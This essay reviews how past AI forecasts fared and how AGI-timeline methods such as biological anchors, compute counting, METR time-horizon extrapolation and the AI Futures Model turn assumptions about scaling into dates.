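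That May, Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five things that AI would be unable to do in 2029: follow a film, answer questions about a novel reliably, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and turn arbitrary published proofs into computer-checkable form. He would lose if AI managed three. The last prediction now looks very weak, because AI helped to write computer-checked proofs of the Navier–Stokes result in September 2026 and of the Riemann hypothesis in November. The prediction about cooking looks much safer. Marcus deserves credit for naming tasks and a date, which few people on either side did.

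Marcus was less careful in 2025. Todd recounts that when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics that July, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt's prediction came true about fourteen months later.

Branwen accused Marcus and others of preparing excuses in 2020, when models began to do well on Winograd schemas, the kind of pronoun puzzle used in WinoGrande. A critic can reasonably decide that a test was worse than it looked, but Branwen is right that critics should say so before models pass it.

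### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year to 2026. He explains in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) that he kept asking what the obvious next step would be. If models predict text well, the next step is to train them to converse. After that, developers would train them to write notes to themselves on the way to an answer, and then combine several models into "bureaucracies" that call on one another and check each other's work. In the essay, people already dream of an assistant that can go online, compare a few prices and buy a USB stick.

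This is why he foresaw reasoning models and agents, which he could not have predicted from a scaling curve alone. He did use curves to predict the size of models, extrapolating from work by Ajeya Cotra, who is known for the "biological anchors" forecast of AGI. He admits that getting the exact years right took some luck.

Kokotajlo was wrong about how developers would build agents. He expected them to merge language models with the game-playing programs of the 2010s and train the result on games such as Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray one another. Instead, they trained models on mathematics, programming and web research. Branwen had made a similar mistake with Gato. Kokotajlo had also imagined assistants that play video games with their owners, and says he should have worked out how much processing all those images would cost and how little anyone would pay for it.

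His largest error was about propaganda. In the story, AI-written persuasion and censorship grow until liberals and conservatives use entirely separate technology. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, though he thinks it is hard to tell how much influence bots have.

The 2025 evaluation covered 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 completely correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong, though the printed totals for the last two groups are each one too low. The share of completely correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year of a story builds on the one before. The evaluator spent about an hour on the marking and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact numbers don't matter much. The technical predictions seemed more accurate than the social ones, and a little too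 cautious.

### Successes that needed other methods

Most of the seven correct predictions came true partly because of methods that the strong scaling hypothesis doesn't mention. Running models for longer improved results because of RL on reasoning problems. Assistants needed RL in specially built practice environments. Video generation needed diffusion, a method that turns random noise into an image step by step. Branwen said in 2022 that nobody had predicted diffusion two years earlier, and that nobody had even tried to explain afterwards why they should have.

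The 2023 revenue and the automation of routine writing depended mostly on large pretrained models, but also on further training to follow instructions, without which GPT-3 was awkward to use. The forecast about PaLM, that one kind of scaling would stop, was correct. The only remaining prediction, that larger models would keep bringing large gains, held until about GPT-4 without much help from other methods.

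Believers in scaling were right about the pace of progress but often wrong, or silent, about how it would happen. That record favours the weak scaling hypothesis, but the missing methods also arrived quickly. Someone who expected those methods to take decades would have made much worse predictions than someone who wrongly thought they were unnecessary.

### Hindsight and vague wording

People still read Branwen and Kokotajlo because so much of what they wrote came true. Few remember the blogger who expected AGI by 2023, even though that prediction relied on one of Branwen's arguments. In 2020, people kept saying that GPT-3 couldn't do something, and then someone would find a prompt that worked. The blogger concluded that the apparent gaps in its abilities weren't real. The argument was a good reason to doubt claims that GPT-3 lacked a particular ability, but it gave no reason to think the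 model had every ability.

Luck alone should produce a few impressive forecasts. If 50 people had each written a detailed story in 2021, with a 5% chance of looking prophetic by accident, there is a 92% chance that at least one would. Nobody knows how many such stories there were. In *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* (2021), Kokotajlo said he expected reality to diverge from his story, and he challenged later critics to produce a trajectory they had written themselves that year. The challenge is fair, and the shortage of rival trajectories makes luck a less convincing explanation of his success, though it also makes his skill hard to measure.

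A forecast's reputation can also exceed its accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of Kokotajlo's essay that "He got it all right", before listing three things he got wrong. By the evaluator's count, slightly over half of the essay's predictions were completely right.

Some predictions were worded so loosely that they could be judged either right or wrong. Kokotajlo wrote that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. The evaluator listed this among his most impressive predictions, but when Collier called it a miss because some bigger models had appeared, Kokotajlo agreed. In the introduction to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen calls an arms race unlikely, but he later asks whether GPT-3 will start one, with models a hundred times larger that act as agents. The answer in a note from October 2025 is "Roughly, yes". A reader could quote the introduction to show that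 Branwen was wrong, or the later passage to show that he was right. In the 2022 list, ChatGPT is both the reason one forecast failed and the surprise that fulfilled another.

In 2020, Branwen demanded that critics name a specific task and a number that would change their minds, but offered few numerical predictions for the believers' side. One was that models would master benchmarks such as WinoGrande by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. GPT-5 would score about 93% on WinoGrande according to the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size.

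*2025 in AI predictions* argues that the term "AGI" is becoming less useful, so forecasters need concrete criteria. It gives a good example from 2023, when Jessica Taylor described a puzzle about a 20-word sequence with certain repetitions and predicted that in 2025 AI would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. She later marked the prediction false and said she had underestimated reasoning models in particular.

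### Which forecasters did best

Formal forecasting panels avoid some of these problems, because everyone answers the same question before the result is known. In October 2026 Todd compared how well several groups had predicted AI progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months typically took six to 18 months.

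| Question | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters | 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
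| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize ones | Over 1,000 AI researchers, in December 2024 | About 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

Todd gave a 7% chance of such a mathematical result by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making real discoveries. He also says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often aimed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

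Other reviews are more favourable to the forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median answers to a survey about that year's benchmarks were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath, for example, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The clear exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 points too low. An earlier analysis of the forecasting site Metaculus, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of compute and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers with what had happened by 2022 and found that their expectations looked "just right" overall. This counts against Branwen's 2020 claim that such researchers had no coherent idea of how progress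 happens.

The errors probably grew after progress sped up. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast of METR's time horizon for all of 2026 that already looked too low by early March.

A group that always expects fast progress will look wise whenever progress is fast, so Todd's 18 months can't show whether the company leaders understood something or were simply optimists at a good time. The Facebook post of 2020 shows how the same optimism fares in a slower period. AI 2027, the scenario Kokotajlo published with colleagues in 2025, is a useful check because it predicted very fast progress and gave numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. Revenue grew faster than predicted. The scenario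 had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Most of the cautious forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

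## How the beliefs are turned into a date for AGI

To turn these beliefs into a date, a forecaster needs to know how far AI is from AGI and how fast it is progressing. Trends in compute, efficiency and time horizons show the rate of progress but not the level at which AGI begins, so forecasters have to choose that threshold themselves. The best-known methods differ mainly in how they choose it.

### An illustrative calculation

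Suppose AGI takes *G* orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more effective compute than the best models of December 2026. If training compute grows by a factor *c* each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor *a*, then

years to AGI = *G* / log₁₀(*c* × *a*)

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending does, and efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates. Effective compute then grows 24-fold a year, or 1.38 orders of magnitude.

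| Invented gap | Years to close it | Date | Growth in training compute by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 orders of magnitude | 4.3 | spring 2031 | about 400-fold |
| 12 orders of magnitude | 8.7 | late summer 2035 | about 170,000-fold |

The speed comes from the belief that compute and investment keep rising. The belief that missing abilities arrive as systems grow leads to the idea that enough effective compute will produce AGI at all. The gaps are invented and could as easily have been 3 or 20.

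If growth continues, raising the threshold for AGI a millionfold delays it by only 4.3 years. Two people who disagree widely about how hard AGI is can therefore both have short timelines, as long as they both expect growth to continue. But it probably won't continue long enough to cover a millionfold difference, because spending can't keep quadrupling much past 2030.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the most influential calculation of this kind in 2020. She wanted to know when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method went roughly like this:

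1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does. This matters only if a network with similar computing power could learn to do what a brain does, so the beliefs about general methods and about abilities arriving with scale both enter here.
2. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such a network with the methods of 2020. GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ FLOP.
3. Reduce that figure each year for algorithmic progress.
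4. Project how much compute a developer could buy each year, from the price of chips and companies' willingness to spend. Steps 3 and 4 rely on the belief in continued growth.
5. Find the year in which the affordable amount exceeds the required amount.

The method makes no use of benchmark scores.

In Step 2, Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses, the "anchors" of the title. Some were based on how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years, because learning to plan further ahead takes more compute. Another was based on the total computation done by all animal brains in evolutionary history, more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP. That total counted only nematode worms and treated the contribution of all other animals as negligible.

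The result was a date in the 2050s. Tom Davidson's 2023 version allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. By then, Cotra had brought her own forecast forward to 2040.

The blog Cold Takes concluded that, over the next century, the world will probably go from having too little compute to run a brain-sized model to having enough for AGI even by conservative estimates. This conclusion needs fewer assumptions than a specific date and is harder to dispute, but it is much less useful for planning.

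### The parameter that did the damage

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews the forecast using a 2025 report card by John Crox. Crox compared the growth rates Cotra and Davidson had assumed with later figures from Epoch AI.

| Yearly growth | Assumed | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
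| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030. In the toy formula, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years to close at the assumed rate and about 12 at the higher one, which shows why the effect is so large.

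Cotra had based her estimate mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that by 2019 an image classifier needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, a famous network from 2012. That is an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She lowered the figure because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet aim at transformative AI. Her argument was reasonable, but she should have raised the figure instead, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, and efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks. Even the unadjusted 68% would have been far below the 200% that Epoch AI found.

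She had warned readers that she'd spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. nostalgebraist noticed this and complained that an elaborate model could depend on one or two numbers that she had barely studied. His main target was the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, but the criticism fits algorithmic progress better. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies AI risks, pointed out that the model used single values for growth rates where it should have used ranges. This made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

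The odd anchors distorted the estimate surprisingly little. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network that plans hours or days ahead would hardly have changed the answer.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's answer in advance, and that she would have adjusted something else if the efficiency figure had been right. The blog's reply was that she'd had only one usable study to work from. The commenter answered that she found about five other reasons to shorten her timelines in her 2022 update, so she could easily have reached a different date. The exchange shows how easily a model with so many adjustable inputs can produce whatever date seems respectable at the time, though it doesn't show that anyone was biased.

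The retrospective can test Cotra's growth rates but not her threshold, because AI hasn't yet reached the amount of compute she thought necessary. The corrected date of 2030 is therefore still a forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a new paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that if deep learning would take until the 2050s, somebody would find a faster route first. Nothing as drastic as he seemed to expect has replaced deep learning, but he was right to expect an earlier date.

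### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a simpler threshold in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He judged that GPT-2 was about as capable as a preschooler and that GPT-4, four years later, was about as capable as a smart high-school student. If effective compute grew by a similar amount over the next four years, he expected a similar improvement, which would produce a model about as capable as an expert by 2027.

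In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing roughly threefold a year. He added gains from "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or time to reason. He concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He argued that hundreds of millions of copies could then automate AI research and quickly produce superintelligence.

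This forecast assumes that compute will keep rising and, because abilities are believed to arrive with scale, that another equal increase will bring another equal improvement. Unhobbling fits the weak scaling hypothesis better than the strong one, because somebody has to invent each change. The comparison with schoolchildren is the weakest part of the argument because it relies on test results. A high-school student who passes an exam can also learn a job over a summer, which GPT-4 could not do.

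Aschenbrenner's forecast for total growth in effective compute has been more accurate than his separate forecasts for training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Ord estimates that GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶. That is an increase of at most 0.7 orders of magnitude in about three and a half years, whereas Aschenbrenner's rate implied 1.75. But if efficiency grew sixfold a year, it added about 2.7 orders of magnitude, for a total of up to about 3.4, compared with the 3.5 his rates implied. Anthropic's largest models may have used more compute, and the sixfold figure is uncertain, so the close match is partly luck.

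A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gives a short version of the argument. Progress could be slower than the trend, on it, or faster, and the commenter reasons that giving each a third of the probability implies a 66% chance of AGI in the next five to ten years. This assumes that the trend reaches AGI within that time, which most sceptics dispute.

### Extending the time horizon

Other forecasters skip compute and extend METR's time horizons. Starting from the 27 hours and the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported, reaching a longer horizon *H* takes

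months = doubling time × log₂(*H* / 27)

| Horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 to 10 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

The last column uses the rate METR first published in March 2025. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that, on the original trend, AI would reach month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031. The dates have since moved earlier because the doubling time keeps shrinking. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. It is now about 110 days.

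This method depends almost entirely on the belief that benchmark gains reflect real capability. The formula doesn't include growth in compute, but the line will keep rising at this rate only if whatever has been driving it continues.

People can also decide too soon that a forecast was wrong. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and she wrote a post called *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November METR reported 27 hours, close to her original median, though it had changed the tasks by then.

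It is unclear what horizon AGI needs. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and much of a person's working year consists of separate, shorter tasks. Employees also leave and hand their projects to others, so even a long project may not need anyone who can work on it for a year. The AI Futures Project guessed that AI could begin seriously improving itself with a horizon of a few weeks to a few months. But an AI may need a much longer measured horizon than that to do ordinary jobs reliably, because the horizon is measured on tidy software tasks at a 50% success rate.

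The type of task matters just as much. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check. Its author had expected them to be four times longer. Naam found that horizons on OpenAI's internal work were 33 times shorter than on benchmarks. The two comparisons use different models and success rates, but together they suggest that horizons vary several hundredfold between types of task. Even if horizons double every 3.6 months, they take nearly three years to grow that much.

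How long people take to complete long tasks is uncertain too. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in the task set METR introduced in January 2026, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting over eight hours, and the times for the rest were estimates.

### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. The forecast behind it extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons to the point where AI could replace a lab's best programmers. It then estimated how much those AI programmers would speed up research and how soon they would lead to better systems.

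The forecast gave a lot of weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the doublings add up to 3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months, after which the horizon is infinite. An infinite horizon would only mean that AI could do a task of any length. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, discusses when this might happen in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). But METR found that an ordinary exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

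The AI 2027 scenario was faster than its team's median forecasts. The team's timelines model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while Lifland's median was 2030. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress in 2025 was 65% as fast as in the scenario. If that pace continued, the step from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

### The AI Futures Model

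The successor came out in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides it into three stages: AI automates coding, then automates "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try), and finally sets off an intelligence explosion. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

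In the original version of the model, time horizons determined how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that just one of the model's 33 parameters, which controls whether horizons grow superexponentially, could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has eight parameters.

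Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 when the model came out, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved it to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that they didn't know what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would do. They added two other ways of setting the threshold, revenue and coding uplift. Uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI, and in its simplest form the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

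months = doubling time × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Here *u* is the uplift today and *U* is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2 and 20, with a doubling time of five months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. The date depends heavily on his estimate of today's uplift. An uplift of 1.04, which he took from METR's study of developers as a rough lower bound, would move the date to spring 2030. The fourfold uplift in a survey of Anthropic's staff would move it to autumn 2027.

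All three ways of setting the threshold gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he found reassuring. They are less independent than they look, because he chose the inputs to each and all three share the same projection of effective compute. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they may have leaned towards their existing views. Their overall forecasts for the Automated Coder still differed widely:

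| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

The model relies on more of the beliefs than the other methods do. Rising compute and better algorithms drive its forecast. It treats the Epoch Capabilities Index as a straight-line function of the logarithm of effective compute, so every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. This puts the belief that abilities come with scale into numerical form. The model then uses benchmarks, uplift or revenue to relate those points to useful work. The August version put the index at 161, rising by 15 points a year. At that rate, the six orders of magnitude in the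 toy calculation would add about 65 points, nearly twice the rise since GPT-4, and bring the index to about 226. The index doesn't show whether a system with that score would be AGI.

### The November 2026 revision

The latest revision followed METR's assessment that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of such a speedup by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

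Their new forecasts are for a superhuman AI researcher, which they define as the point where a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They tried several methods:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | late 2027 |
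| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the authors now think this milestone will probably come in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling would be a big change. If hardware grows at the old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and the growth rates in the toy calculation give 2.8. If labour and experiments matter equally to research, labour has to speed up by roughly the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, she gets a factor of four to nine, then raises it to about ten because new ideas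 get harder to find. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Her own 2020 model had pointed to the 2050s.

The November forecasts deserve less confidence than six similar dates might suggest. Several of the methods use data from the same company, and two use its staff's impressions or ratings. The revision relies on METR's heavily redacted assessment, and Tadepalli disputes its estimate of AI's share of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues haven't worked out why their model missed the acceleration, although they still use a filtered version of the model.

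Besides the five beliefs, these forecasts require that AI speed up its own development enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A superhuman AI researcher isn't yet AGI, since it might be very bad at running a school or negotiating a contract. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, so they expect the remaining abilities to come very soon after research ability.

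## Which beliefs short timelines depend on

A forecaster can test which of the five beliefs matter by dropping one at a time, while keeping the other four, and recalculating the date. Dropping a belief means no longer assuming it is true, without assuming it is false. A convenient starting point is the simple extrapolation of METR's time horizons, which reaches 2,000 hours, or one working year, in autumn 2028.

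The predicted date of AGI depends on continued growth and on test performance carrying over to real work. It also requires that no missing ability stays missing for long, which is a weaker claim than the belief that missing abilities arrive with scale. The beliefs that general methods win and that prediction amounts to intelligence explain the trends, but extending the trends doesn't require them.

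### Beliefs that explain the trends

The formula for extrapolating time horizons uses only today's horizon, a doubling time and a target horizon, so it would give the same date even if every gain since 2019 had come from hand-made tricks. But someone who rejects the bitter lesson has one less reason to expect the trend to last, because researchers could run out of tricks. Forecasts based on estimates of the brain's computation, such as Cotra's in 2020, do depend on the bitter lesson.

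The compression thesis is also easier to give up than its prominence suggests. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) stages a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic. The Skeptic argues that Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, that knowing it afterwards did not make him more intelligent, and that Plato was not stupid for lacking modern biology. A language model is a compression made by a training algorithm, so, on the Skeptic's argument, its quality doesn't show that the model can make such compressions itself.

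This is a good objection to the slogan, but it doesn't change the predicted date of AGI. Whether a system can do a researcher's job doesn't depend on whether anyone calls it intelligent. The Believer adds that engineers built steam engines about a century before anyone fully understood thermodynamics.

The compression thesis gives forecasters a reason to expect abilities that nobody has tested. If predicting text requires understanding everything people write about, a model that improves at programming should also be improving at law and management. Without the thesis, a forecaster has to measure those other improvements, and the evidence for them is thinner.

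### A missing idea

Suppose AGI needs one idea that nobody has had yet, perhaps a way of learning on the job, and that researchers have a 5% chance of finding it each year. The average wait is then 1/0.05 = 20 years, which is longer than the median of about 14 years because a few very long waits raise the average. The chance of finding the idea within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, so the forecast would no longer count as short even if AGI followed the discovery immediately. If AGI needed two such ideas, and researchers looked for both at once, the chance of finding both within ten years would be 16%.

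Few people are sure that an idea is missing, though. Let *q* be the probability that existing methods will produce AGI within ten years, and *d* the chance of finding the missing idea in that time if they won't. Then

P(AGI within ten years) = *q* + (1 − *q*)*d*

The last column of the table shows how large *q* has to be for an even chance of AGI within ten years.

| Yearly chance of finding the idea | Average wait | Chance within ten years (*d*) | *q* needed |
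|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 20 years | 40% | 16% |
| 10% | 10 years | 65% | 0% |

These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. But the calculation shows that someone can think existing methods will probably fail and still have short timelines.

In 2023, Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to AGI by 2040, a date too far off to count as a short timeline. He gave the other 30% to the Skeptic being right, in which case he thought AGI would take much longer.

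He worried most about a shortage of data. His Skeptic estimates that training an AI to write a convincing scientific paper would take 10³⁵ FLOP and 100,000 times more text than seemed to be available. A new architecture probably wouldn't help, because it would have to be a bigger improvement than the Transformer was. Continued progress therefore depended on whether models could learn from data they generated themselves. The Believer expects this to work once a model gets a hard problem right one time in a hundred, because developers can then reward the successes until they become common.

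The Believer was right about problems with checkable answers. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model less than nine months after Patel published the essay. The figure of 10³⁵ FLOP also looks far too high, since models now produce publishable mathematics and, by Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Another of the Skeptic's complaints has lasted longer: an idea has to appear many times in training before a model can use it widely, whereas a child who learns that the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently.

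Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doesn't expect language models to scale to superintelligence at all, and estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him. He says many of them readily admit that a different kind of AI might get there first, but answer every other question as if it won't. If he is right, that other kind of AI could still arrive at any time, but trends in language models are a poor guide to when.

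One respondent to Byrnes gave a 65% chance that language models will essentially scale to automating AI research, assuming AGI arrives before 2035. The respondent put the chance that they will scale to superintelligence at only about 30%, and said this wasn't a "very load bearing" part of their view. The remark was about how gradually superintelligence would arrive, but it also applies to when, since language models that had automated research could look for the missing idea themselves.

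Another commenter suggested that if language models haven't automated AI research by 2030 to 2032, when growth in compute has to slow and new text runs short, AGI probably needs a different approach. As a test of the belief that language models are enough, this is fairer than most because it sets a date by which believers should change their minds.

### Transfer from tests to real work

Unless gains on benchmarks transfer to other work, extending a benchmark trend only predicts when models will reach a given score. *METR Time Horizons* argues that at least one of three things must be true: models could max out METR's and Epoch AI's benchmarks without being AGI, the recent pace is temporary, or AGI is on track for the late 2020s. It acknowledges that METR tests coding, which labs focus on, and checks the trend against the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose growth sped up at about the same time.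 That index also consists of benchmarks, so it can't rule out that benchmarks in general overstate what models can do at work.

Forecasters have to bridge this gap with judgement. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. The change may well have been right, but he made it because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, not because of a measurement. If horizons double every four months, as he then estimated, the change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

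Amodei's remaining doubts fit the removal test well. He gives a 10% chance to AGI taking more than ten years, half of it for disruptions that would end growth in compute and half for tasks whose results are hard to verify. He told Patel that in the second case, models would do every task whose results can be checked and many others, but would never quite master work like discovering the gene-editing method CRISPR.

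Patel doubted that such models could even automate software engineering, because engineers also write about what direction a project should take. Amodei replied that setting a grand vision is the company's job, though he agreed that engineers write design documents. Five per cent seems low for a weakness that METR and Epoch AI can still detect easily, although ten years is a long time at the current pace.

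The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly even if the systems are very capable. People who define AGI by a system's capabilities can agree with them and still expect it soon. Their view implies a later date under a definition based on economic effects, such as Cotra's "transformative AI".

Amodei himself warns against inferring too much from the share of code that AI writes. He describes a series of steps that people tend to confuse:

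1. Models write 90% of the lines of code.
2. They write all of them.
3. They do 90% of software engineers' tasks from start to finish, including testing and setting up systems.
4. They do all of today's tasks.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

He considers the first step a very weak standard. Patel pointed out that compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, already write all the code in a sense, and said he saw no flood of new software in early 2026. Amodei expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology but not instantly, with large companies adopting a tool many months after startups do. If he is right, slow adoption would delay AGI's effects by years at most, but the delay could be much longer if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

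### Slower growth in compute

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what a compute slowdown would do to time horizons. In their model, the horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*, and efficiency improves through experiments that use compute *E*:

*Y* = F(*AC*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ

Here β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ how much extra experiments help. In the long run, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates. Given those steady rates, if training and experiments each take a fixed share of a lab's research compute, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would halve the horizon's.

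To check this, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where compute varies but methods stay nearly the same. The logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude. The researchers don't consider the result decisive. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and they inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks.

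They then used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which imply that growth will slow after about 2028. In that case, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than the trend suggests. Longer horizons and higher reliability are delayed more because models are further from reaching them when growth slows.

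Progress is already ahead of these dates. The study assumed that horizons double every seven months. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in September 2027, well before the slowdown. By the end of 2029, the horizon on METR's tidy tasks would exceed 15 working years. If the horizon on messy work remained 33 times shorter, as in Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal figures, it would be about half a working year.

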